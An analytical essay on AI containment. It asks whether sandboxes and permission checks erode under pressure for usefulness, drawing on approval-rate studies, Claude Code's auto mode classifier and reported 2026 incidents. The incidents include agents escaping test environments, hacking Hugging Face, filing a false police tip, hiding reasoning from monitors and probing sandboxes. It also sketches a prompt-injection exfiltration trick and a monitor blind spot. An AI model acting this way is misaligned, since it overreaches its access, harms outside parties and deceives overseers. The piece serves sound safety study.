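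A bigger difficulty is that keeping a model internal does not box it. Deciding who may use a model is separate from deciding what the model may reach. An unreleased agent with access to its company's code and computers has few users, but it has far more direct reach than a public chatbot with millions of users and no tools. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and unreleased models were involved in OpenAI's escape of July 2026.

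Competitive pressure to open the box may be strongest for internal use. A company that withholds a model from customers loses income, but it can still use the model to write code and run experiments, and so build the next model sooner. The model is more useful for this work if it can use the company's computers freely than if it is kept behind an air gap. Competition could therefore lead a company to open the box internally while appearing restrained because it withholds releases.

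The Axios report shows that rivalry does not predetermine every release decision, but it provides little evidence about isolation. Testing that would require a company that kept its strongest model isolated even from its own systems while a rival gained ground by connecting one.

### Closing the box again, and seeing the harm in time

An opening made in software should be easy to reverse, since the setting that turns on network access can also turn it off. If so, operators could open the box a little, watch what happened and close it at the first sign of trouble. Chalmers proposed something similar, with limited communication first and wider access once people had judged that the AI had the right properties.

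The reply is that closing the box again takes more than changing a setting back. Once customers rely on an AI that reads their email, turning off its access stops their work, and they will complain far more than if they had never had the feature. The Pentagon could ban flash drives in a day, but people still had files to move. Some effects of opening the box are also permanent. Nobody can recall a leaked document or be sure of finding every copy of an AI that has copied itself elsewhere. Opening the box in stages works only if the early stages reveal the danger before one of these things happens.

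Defenders of boxes have their best answer to the last premise, which concerns whether keepers would find out that an AI is dangerous. They can reply that a box is meant to reveal danger. *The AGI Containment Problem* treats containment as a way to test an AI before use, so that its defects show up while they can do little damage. If the tests are good, keepers do not have to guess whether the AI is dangerous.

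An AI may behave well because it is being tested. Axios's sources said that some internal models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. One researcher told Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Such a model could pass its tests and reassure the people containing it, even though the result would be little evidence that it was safe.

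The same report suggests that this premise is the most likely of the five to change. The staff were alarmed because they saw dangerous behaviour before release. People who run an ordinary network rarely have such a reason to hold back, because the network looks the same after a defence is removed. The pressure to open the box will meet more resistance if researchers get better at detecting such behaviour. But if models get better at hiding it first, that resistance may fade while it is still needed.

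### Was boxing ever seriously tried?

Some people who care about AI safety dispute the claim that AI boxes will inevitably be opened. They say Yudkowsky and others argued so successfully that no box could hold a superintelligence that hardly anyone pressed AI companies to build one. The companies then connected their models to the internet without having to overrule anybody. On this view, the lack of boxes does not prove that boxes cannot withstand commercial pressure.

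The objection is partly wrong about the history. Chalmers recommended virtual worlds, Armstrong and his co-authors wanted physical confinement in every case, and Yampolskiy designed a confinement protocol. He wrote in *The AI containment problem*, a popular version of that work, that long-term confinement was unlikely but might give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution. But these were proposals in papers and essays, and a company could ignore them without consequence.

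The absence of AI boxes has at least three possible explanations. Companies may have found boxes too costly, heard that they were futile, or thought their models were too weak to need them. Sotala applied the last explanation to the AI research of 2016. Many systems were then connected directly to the internet, and he thought it was reasonable for researchers to take no precautions.

A rough calculation shows how little the absence proves. Say that strong commercial pressure would leave the world without strict boxes 95 per cent of the time, and that weak pressure would still do so 80 per cent of the time, because of the other two explanations. Someone who began with even odds on strong pressure should then move to

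0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54 per cent

which is hardly a change. The 80 per cent is a guess, but any high figure gives a similar answer.

Defenders of the original view can reply that a campaign would have failed because the companies wanted to build the most capable products they could. That may well be true, but the reply assumes what the absence of boxes was supposed to prove.

The futility argument also had a wider effect than it justified, since it concerned only an AI far cleverer than its keepers. Chalmers thought such an AI would almost certainly get out if it wanted to, but he still expected boxes to be useful for a while with weaker ones. A box might handicap an early AI, much as playing without its queen and rooks might make a strong chess program lose to someone it usually beats. The box might at least make the AI's first attempt to get out easier to notice.

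Better evidence would come from boxes that people have built. Programmers put AI models into sandboxes for ordinary engineering reasons. If the behavioural claim is right, people should have loosened those sandboxes as the models became more useful, and given usefulness as the reason.

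## How AI products were connected and how users stopped checking them

AI companies usually announce when they connect a model to something new and explain why, so their announcements can be used to test the behavioural claim. In *WebGPT*, an early research project of this kind at OpenAI, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave the language model GPT-3 a text-only web browser to help it write paragraph-length answers to open-ended questions. They used an ordinary search engine because such engines were "already very powerful" and indexed up-to-date documents. The model could search, follow links, scroll and quote, but it had no command for filling in forms. People preferred its answers to the highest-voted answers on Reddit 69 per cent of the time. Nakano and colleagues also thought that the burden of proving web access safe should rise as models became more capable.

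In March 2023 OpenAI began using plugins to connect its chatbot, ChatGPT, to outside services such as the travel site Expedia. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) says that users had been asking for plugins since ChatGPT came out, and that plugins could act on a user's behalf, "increasing the usefulness of the system overall". OpenAI held some access back. ChatGPT's new browser could request pages but not submit forms, and the sandbox in which ChatGPT ran its own code had no internet connection. OpenAI admitted that the lack of a connection limited what the sandbox could do, but called it "the right initial tradeoff".

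On 22 October 2024, Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced a public test of a Claude model that could operate a computer by moving a cursor, clicking and typing. Anthropic explained that "a vast amount of modern work happens via computers". A model that can use the same software as a person doesn't need a plugin for each program.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, started out more isolated. When OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) announced it on 16 May 2025, each agent worked in its own cloud container, and OpenAI cut off internet access before the task began. Eighteen days later, OpenAI let users turn internet access on. Codex could then "install dependencies, upgrade packages, run tests that need external resources", according to an OpenAI passage quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Codex Agent Codes, Fixes Bugs, and Writes Tests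 for ‘Legitimate Tasks’*. Access stayed off by default, and users could control which sites Codex reached, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

A few weeks later, some users lost the internet access switch and could not find out why. In the forum thread *Codex missing internet access controls*, one of them called internet access a "killer feature" and the only reason to choose Codex over its rivals. A single complaint proves little, but it is how one would expect people to react to losing access they had come to rely on.

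Claude Code went further, because it runs on the user's own machine with access to files, the command line and the network. Without that access, coding agents have "limited usefulness", according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. Anthropic has also given Claude more access to the company's own systems. A year earlier, it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but it now describes such access as routine and says its developers "are more productive for it".

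Companies did loosen the restrictions as models improved, and they gave usefulness as the reason. The total reach of their products grew enormously, though this is not erosion in the strict sense, because the companies changed their policies openly. Their announcements are weaker evidence of how much usefulness mattered compared with other motives, since they are partly advertisements and a company is unlikely to announce that it connected a model because a rival had. Anthropic also argues that better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, though it says the damage one failure could do has grown. That may justify the wider access at Anthropic, but it can hardly explain why OpenAI connected Codex, because eighteen days is too short to learn much about safety from use. OpenAI had probably planned the connection before the launch.

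### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

At first, Claude Code relied on approval prompts. Anthropic thought this would work because the typical user was a developer who could tell what a command would do. But approval fatigue appeared within weeks, and users approved about 93 per cent of prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

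A high approval rate is poor evidence of carelessness, because most requests are harmless and a careful person would approve them too. Let d be the share of requests that are dangerous, c the share of dangerous requests that users refuse, and f the share of harmless requests that they refuse anyway, perhaps because they would rather do the job another way. Then

approval rate = 1 − dc − (1 − d)f

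If one request in a thousand is dangerous and users refuse 3 per cent of the harmless ones, users who catch every dangerous request will approve 96.9 per cent of all requests, and users who catch none will approve 97.0 per cent. The published rate is compatible with either. The rise from 93 to 97 per cent does not show that users became less careful, since newer models may have made fewer requests worth refusing.

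Anthropic points out that users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but only 3 per cent of permission requests. This shows that users are willing to say no. But even a careful user would reject plans more often than commands, because people can reject a plan when they prefer another approach, and most of the commands that follow an agreed plan are routine.

The sessions without prompts are more telling, because users have no chance to refuse a request. In June 2026, 25 per cent of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts, even though the command that turns it on includes the word "dangerously". Some of these users presumably ran Claude Code inside a virtual machine or a container, where a mistake does less damage, and Anthropic advised against using the setting anywhere else. But in a small survey in *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a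 new sandbox for coding agents, 35 of 68 agent users had never used a sandbox. Twenty-one of those 35 had never considered it, and nine thought the extra security was not worth the effort.

### A planted command

To measure how often people catch a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it told them was a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did nothing, but the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, a Claude Code feature in which a classifier (a second AI model) reviews actions in place of the user.

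The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6 per cent, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89 per cent. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
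| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If each command had needed approval from both auto mode and a person, they would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode stopped by itself.

The testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17 per cent of those that came early to about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but testers who clicked through quickly were probably also more likely to reach 50 prompts, which could account for part of the fall.

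Anthropic was studying its own product, and it published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The testers were also paid to work on somebody else's project, so they had little to lose if a command deleted it, whereas a developer could lose months of work. This probably made them less careful than real users, though knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The 13.6 per cent is therefore at best a rough guide to how developers behave on their own projects.

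People did much better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action refused these seven actions 59.6 per cent of the time.

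The test was easier in several ways. Each prompt described the action in plain language, and 18 prompts are too few to cause much fatigue. Seven of the 18 actions were also ones the user had not requested, so participants had good reason to stay alert. But some of the seven were so mild that refusing them hardly mattered, and 30 of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. People can apparently review actions fairly well when prompts are easy to understand and often worth refusing, but prompts in a long coding session are usually neither.

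### What developers say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, just under half said they read the requests carefully. About a fifth approved by default, and a third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster", a complaint that the compliance budget would predict.

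But 77 per cent also said they checked more closely when an agent tried to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If that is accurate, developers should catch far more than 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. Either Anthropic's testers were unusually careless, or people overestimate how closely they check. Both are plausible, and we can't tell which is true from a survey.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 coding-agent users more specific questions in August and September. Of these users, 64 per cent said they often approved at least one of seven listed types of action without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21 per cent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 per cent for using the internet or connected tools.

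Among respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the other respondents. This difference could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the code is no substitute for reviewing the actions, because an agent can upload a private file without leaving any trace in the code it writes.

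Among respondents who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both how many incidents they heard of and how many actions they approved. People who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical harm also reported less careful approval for six of the seven types. More warnings are therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

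The 64 per cent figure is self-reported and doesn't measure errors, since it makes sense to approve a familiar, harmless command without studying it. Some developers have also replaced approving each command with monitoring the agent as it works. In the same survey, 57 per cent said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary. Anthropic similarly found that experienced users of Claude Code let it act without asking roughly twice as often as new users did, but also interrupted it more often. Monitoring works well when an agent is heading in the wrong direction, but a single harmful command may finish before anyone can react.

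### Automatic review becomes the default

Anthropic first released auto mode as a preview on 24 March 2026. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explained that with manual prompts, "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". Anthropic still recommended using auto mode in isolated environments then.

In auto mode, Claude can read files and edit the project without review, but the classifier checks riskier actions, such as most shell commands, before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages. A quick first check errs on the side of blocking. In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions, it wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent. A slower second check reviews the flagged actions, which reduced the false alarms to 0.4 per cent. The classifier sees the user's messages and Claude's actions but not Claude's explanations, so Claude cannot talk it into a bad decision. If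 the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer way or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

On 14 August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. By late November, its documentation listed auto mode as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, except in organisations that use a special configuration for American health-privacy law. In the August announcement, Anthropic cited both safety and output as reasons for the change. Business customers who adopted auto mode submitted about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed code changes), though teams that were already producing more may have been quicker to adopt it.

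The safeguard seems to have given way to convenience. The prompts interrupted people's work, so people stopped reading them or turned them off, and then the company stopped requiring them. Gwern's argument from speed predicts this. The change also leaves some users worse protected. Anthropic tested an earlier version of auto mode on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17 per cent of them. Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for somebody who reviews every action carefully. Less than five months after recommending that people use auto mode in isolated environments, the company made it the default for people working on their own computers.

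The alternative view is that the prompts had already failed and Anthropic replaced them with something better. Data from real use give this some support. In May and June 2026, Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. The figures also exclude sessions that the safety systems failed to flag.

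For most users, the second view fits the evidence better. Auto mode stopped 83 per cent of the unwanted actions in Anthropic's earlier test and 89 per cent in the tester study. Both figures are well above the 59.6 per cent that Yan's participants managed under easier conditions, although the tests measured different things. But the kind of safeguard users would accept still depended on convenience. The prompts failed because they got in the way of useful work, and Anthropic chose a replacement that mostly does not.

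The new default does less for users who had no protection because they had already set Claude Code to skip its prompts. They keep that setting unless they accept a request to change it, which Claude Code displays at most once.

How often auto mode leaves the decision to the user also matters. In another version of Yan's experiment, a model reviewed each action first and referred doubtful ones to the participant. It referred all seven unrequested actions, but participants refused only 53.9 per cent of them, slightly fewer than when they had to approve everything. Auto mode avoids relying on the user's judgement when Claude finds a safer way to proceed after a block. But if Claude asks for permission instead, or Claude Code goes back to manual prompts, the user may well approve what the classifier has blocked.

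Better review may also encourage people to give agents more work. In the tester study, 910 dangerous commands got past the testers and 116 got past auto mode:

910 / 116 ≈ 7.8

If real use resembled the study, agents would have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous actions for the number that got through to match the number under manual prompts. A 25 per cent rise in pull requests is far smaller than that. However, the ratio counts every dangerous action equally, and a missed command does more damage if the agent can reach a company's live systems than if it can reach only a test project. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

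The programmer Simon Willison, who writes about the security of AI agents, agreed that automatic review was better than constant prompts. But Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, wrote that it had still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation that it resisted prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. Anthropic had commissioned an outside test in which none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its latest models in auto mode. This is weak evidence for auto mode itself, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time against those models even with permission checks off.

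As an example of an attack that might get through, Willison describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some model files before it runs the tests. The program that supposedly fetches them sends the user's data to an attacker. To a reviewer, the command looks like routine preparation for the user's task. Willison would rather find a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Limiting access can also mean fewer interruptions for users. In one case, a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84 per cent.

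## Internet access in AI laboratories' test environments in 2026

Before AI companies release a model, they test how well it can break into computers. They usually switch off the filters that stop customers from using the model for attacks, so that they can measure its full ability. They then rely much more on the network boundary to prevent real attacks. In July 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each found that models in such tests had acted against real organisations on the internet. All three have explained how the models got a connection and what they did in response, so their accounts can be used to examine how far isolation was weakened to allow useful work.

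### OpenAI's package server

OpenAI trains and tests many of its models in containers, each of which gives a model a small working computer. Network rules varied with the task, and some containers were supposed to have no internet access. But containers could still install software from a package server inside OpenAI's research network, and that server was connected to the internet. Some experiments could also read web pages through WebCache, a second service that applied central controls.

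In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI writes that it used the package server to allow necessary installations while reducing direct contact with outside sites, and to make its systems more reliable. It says the controls "balanced security and utility" given what it understood about the threat at the time. The server was therefore there because it was useful, and it gave an offline container an indirect connection that could extend to the whole internet.

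Models got through the server to the internet, and in July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around 26 May, an internal OpenAI team had already noticed agents using the internet when the rules did not allow it. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws, and saw that agents were using the package server to leave each other messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy activity knocked out the server.

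The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the server. They took it offline, replaced it with a rebuilt version, blocked the flaw the agents had used and limited the requests agents could make. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed, so the repair seemed to be holding. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents had reached the internet again through another previously unknown flaw.

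The break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI, a customer, asked the next day whether its own data was affected. OpenAI re-examined its tests after an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July it found evidence that the intruders might be its own models.

OpenAI's account suggests that it let the run continue, and resumed testing after two days of repairs, because it had not recognised the problem, although both decisions look like putting convenience ahead of caution. It gives no reason for either. The responders of 27 June had noted the messages between agents, but when the leaders in charge of incident response dealt with the outage a week later, they did not know about the messages or did not see why they mattered. OpenAI may have resumed testing simply because it thought it had repaired the fault. It concedes that, with hindsight,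 some of the early signs could have led it to act sooner.

### A connection nobody knew about

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed. Irregular, an outside testing firm, had built the environment for all six. The prompts described the environment to Claude as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

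Neither company knew this until the review. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either. In a September assessment, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident that the first search had missed. It dated from January and involved the same partner. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, which helps explain why the connection went unnoticed for so long. Anyone sampling the records would almost certainly have seen only tests going as planned. Checking the network would have been more reliable, and Anthropic accepts that carefully checking every connection before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

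### Access on purpose

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the agents needed to download tools, and that the institute wanted to test them under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. Internet access was standard in AISI's hacking tests, although its other tests had fine-grained network controls.

On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. In 10 of 122 runs of one challenge, agents had taken 19 actions that went beyond the test, some of them aimed at real people. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious one, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI has found no resulting harm.

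AISI's sandbox separated the agents from the institute's own systems, and none of them tried to break out of it. But the sandbox did little to protect anyone else. The same was true of Anthropic's tests, which ran on machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. An organisation concerned mainly with its own losses would design its isolation this way, though nothing in either account shows that anyone reasoned like that. The testers may have assumed the danger would stay inside the exercise. Anthropic remarks that a test environment full of fictional targets can seem low-risk because nothing in it is real.

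AISI acknowledges that the access was still there because it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

### Exception, error or escape

In the autumn, Anthropic extended its search from hacking tests to ordinary tests and its staff's own use of Claude, and found more cases. Search Engine Journal reports that models had submitted real forms on live websites and bypassed restrictions on paid public data. One sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide, which the department's system flagged as spam. The models in these cases were generally supposed to have internet access, but used it in ways they should not have.

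| Opening | Kind | Reason for the opening |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package server | Escape, through a service the policy allowed | Containers needed software |
| Irregular's test environment | Configuration error | A misunderstanding |
| Live websites in Anthropic's ordinary tests | Approved access | Some tasks used real web pages |
| Live internet in AISI's hacking tests | Exception that had become standard | Agents needed tools, and AISI wanted realistic tests |

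AISI's case is the best support for the erosion argument. People with authority approved internet access because it made their work better, the access became routine, and nobody withdrew it when it became dangerous. But the case does not quite fit the strict definition of erosion, because the system's reach had not grown. The agents of July 2026 had the same internet access that their predecessors had used without comparable trouble, but they could do more with it, so the policy had become too permissive even though nobody had relaxed it. Ordinary networks also have this problem as attackers improve, but it develops much more slowly.

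Anthropic's ordinary tests are similar, though the harm was smaller. They also show that exceptions are hard to count when access is the default. If a web-search test uses the live web by design, no one has to request access, so the test won't appear on any list of approved exceptions.

The escape at OpenAI supports a different part of the case for pessimism, the conceptual claim that a useful box is never completely closed. The containers needed software, which had to come from outside. The escape is poor evidence that operators keep widening the channel, because OpenAI's repairs in early July restricted what agents could request from the server, although they left it connected. The single decision on 27 June to let the run continue is also not enough to establish normalization of deviance.

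The errors in Irregular's environment give almost no support to the argument that isolation erodes when it gets in the way of useful work, because people also make configuration errors when they are under no pressure. Somebody may have connected the machines on purpose, believing the other company wanted it, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests this.

### Closing the connections

When AISI's staff saw what was happening, they ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. On 20 July OpenAI stopped ExploitGym from running and at first blocked all outbound network access from its containers. It later removed the package server from that environment, which it had not done after the outage two weeks earlier. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model that had caused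 most of the damage.

AISI and Anthropic then made changes that were meant to last. AISI now requires a justification for internet access in each test, whereas its hacking tests previously had it by default. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from 31 August, says its hacking tests were running again, but now by default in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model itself, which staff should verify before every test. Anthropic asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced filters to commit to the same practice. It had also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, as part of a security drive that began in April, before anyone knew of these incidents.

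On 9 October Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Until then the restriction had covered only hacking tests and some others that it considered high-risk. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company thought the new cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier ones. The October cutoff is therefore the strongest evidence against the idea that test environments only ever become less isolated. Almost any organisation will shut something for a while after a disaster, but Anthropic gave up a useful connection over fairly minor incidents.

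One reason may be that testers can observe their models' actions much more easily than a network administrator can see what a forgotten firewall rule lets through. Tests can record every action a model takes and much of its reasoning, so Anthropic could search months of tests for harm that nobody had reported. One premise of the argument that AI boxes will be opened is that the harm is not visible beforehand. In this case, it became visible after a few months, and the people running the tests responded.

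The closures are recent and may not last. The Pentagon's first ban on flash drives lasted fifteen months before commanders got some of them back, and by early December 2026 Anthropic's October cutoff had lasted eight weeks. No outside regulator imposed the new rules, so the companies can relax them. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported at the beginning of September that both companies had slowed or paused some of their work but neither was stopping.

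The closures affected tests, not the products that bring in money. According to Search Engine Journal, Anthropic announced no change to customers' web access in October. In August, two weeks after it reported the break-ins, the company had begun making auto mode the default in Claude Code, so that agents on users' own computers could do more without asking. The difference may be justified, since customers' models have filters that the models in hacking tests lacked, and Anthropic found that those filters would have blocked the three incidents it reported in July. But the behavioural claim would also predict this difference, because a company loses much more by disconnecting customers than by disconnecting tests.

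### What it costs to test offline

AISI measures what an AI could do for an attacker, and real attackers have the internet, so disconnecting its tests makes them less realistic. If an agent fails an offline test because it could not download a common tool, the model may look safer than it is. The institute is trying to keep its tests realistic by controlling which parts of the network agents can reach, which takes more work than leaving the connection open or cutting it.

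Isolation also makes models harder to compare. Developers commonly compare their models on public web-search benchmarks, which run on the live internet by default. Anthropic has dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline. A score from stored pages may not be comparable with a rival's score from the live web, so a company that stays offline longer than its competitors could find it harder to show customers how good its model is. This would be a small version of the competitive pressure Sotala described.

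Stored pages make tests more consistent because every model sees the same content, whereas the live web changes between tests. But someone has to build and maintain the copies. In one of Anthropic's cases, a model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. A copy prevents this only if the model cannot reach the real site.

Removing internet access can create a new danger by making tasks that depend on it impossible. On 8 May, an agent in an OpenAI training run had to complete a spreadsheet, with links to files on Google Drive that it could not open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually attacked the package server, without success on that occasion.

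OpenAI's figures from ExploitGym suggest that this was part of a pattern. The test has 898 tasks, and no model has ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. Relative to their numbers, the unsolved tasks therefore came up

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47 times as often as the rest.

Some of that difference is unsurprising, since an agent that has solved a task has nothing left to ask about. Agents also spent longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that they were more likely to probe their sandbox the longer they worked. Even so, the figure implies that a laboratory that cuts the connection without changing the tasks gives its agents more reasons to attack the boundary. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that each challenge can be solved before they run it. AISI is adding similar checks because some of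 its prompts had wrongly led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. It also notes that impossible tasks cannot fully explain the misbehavior, since some agents misbehaved when they had everything they needed.

### Getting the internet back

Anthropic plans to keep live internet access off until it has confirmed that its security and monitoring reliably catch this kind of behaviour. It does not appear to have announced that it has restored access.

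The condition is harder to meet than it may seem. When Anthropic tried its new measures on the cases it had reported, they blocked every one. But if a monitor misses a share m of all such actions, the chance that it will still catch n known cases is

(1 − m)^n

In a test of ten cases, a number chosen only for illustration, a monitor that misses one action in ten would catch all ten 35 per cent of the time. It would need to catch about 30 independent cases in a row to give reasonable confidence that it misses fewer than one in ten. Known cases are also easier to catch than new ones, because engineers can study them while building the monitor. In September Anthropic found that one set of monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the most worrying of its incidents. Claude Mythos 5 had written that it was in a simulation, whether or not it believed this, and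 the monitors treated the claim as true. The monitors that block actions as they happen did catch the incident.

OpenAI has chosen a different arrangement, in which some research can regain internet access on request. Under its new rules, technical controls block high-risk work from accessing the internet, either directly or through another service. The one exception is a service that supplies cached web pages to workflows that need them. Other research may use the same service, and may also fetch live pages, but only "on a case-by-case basis".

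Exceptions have usually begun this way, but OpenAI has avoided the worst features of older arrangements. All the approved traffic goes through one service, so the company can count the exceptions and shut them all off together. Firewalls that the containers cannot change enforce the limits separately, and other systems monitor for attempts to get round them. An approved exception at OpenAI is therefore less likely to go unnoticed than the telephone line at Davis-Besse was.

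OpenAI's published plan sets no expiry date for the exceptions and no limit on their number. It also repeats the arrangement that failed in July, in which a connected service sits next to supposedly isolated containers, although OpenAI says it is hardening such services. Cached pages are fairly safe as long as the service only provides copies it already has. Sooner or later, an agent will request a page that isn't cached. Refusing the request may make the task impossible, but fetching the page means that an agent inside the container has caused a request to the live internet. Researchers will probably want live fetching more often as their agents take on longer tasks. The number of live-fetching approvals that OpenAI grants, refuses and later withdraws would be a good measure of whether its isolation is eroding.

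## How least privilege is meant to remove the need for exceptions

An OpenAI researcher who wants to use live web pages in an experiment has to ask for an exception, because the general rule forbids it. Under least privilege, each task starts with no access and whoever assigns the task grants what it needs, so nobody has to break or bend a rule to do ordinary work. People would still want more access whenever it was useful, but they could get it without opening up the whole system.

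### Three principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight principles for designing protection in computers, and the idea that least privilege can remove the need for exceptions depends on three of them. The first is least privilege itself, which limits the damage from an accident or error. It also makes misuse easier to investigate, because an auditor only has to examine the programs that held the misused privilege.

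Another is denial by default, under which a program has no access unless a rule grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that this makes mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator forgets to grant a permission, the program stops working and somebody soon complains, whereas forgetting to forbid one breaks nothing and may go unnoticed for years. Denial by default is good for security, but it guarantees a steady supply of complaints, and many exceptions begin with a complaint from somebody with a deadline.

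The third principle, "psychological acceptability", is meant to deal with this. Protection should be so easy to use that people routinely apply it correctly. It should also match how users already think about what they are protecting, because people make mistakes when they have to translate what they want into unfamiliar rules. The clinicians who put cups over sensors had a system that denied access by default but was not acceptable in this sense.

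### Capabilities and ambient authority

On most computers, a program asks for a file by name, and the operating system checks whether the person running the program may open it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this ambient authority, meaning that the program can use any of the user's permissions without selecting one. The paper compares it to a building without keys, where each door opens when the right person walks up.

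A capability is a reference that names a resource and permits its use. Saltzer and Schroeder describe it in their glossary as an unforgeable ticket. Anyone can type the name of a file, but a program can use a capability only after receiving it from another program or the system.

A case called the confused deputy shows why the name and the permission should come together. A compiler, which translates programmers' code into a form the computer can run, had permission to write its charges to a file called BILL. Users told the compiler where to put its output, so a user who typed "BILL" could make it overwrite the billing records without having permission to change them. With capabilities, the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and would have had none for BILL.

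AI agents have the same problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) treats prompt injection as a kind of confused deputy, because an agent that follows instructions hidden in an email acts on them with its user's authority. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* recommends the capability approach for agents. This approach helps agents less than it helps the compiler, because hidden instructions may still lead an agent to misuse a capability it has, even though they can't give it a new one.

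A program can also pass on a weaker version of a capability and later cut it off. Suppose that an accounts program holds a capability for a ledger, and a tax program needs to read last year's entries:

1. The accounts program creates a small go-between and gives it the capability for the ledger.
2. The go-between accepts requests to read last year's entries and refuses everything else.
3. The accounts program gives the tax program a capability for the go-between, and none for the ledger.
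4. When the tax return is finished, the accounts program tells the go-between to stop. The tax program still has its capability, but the capability no longer leads anywhere.

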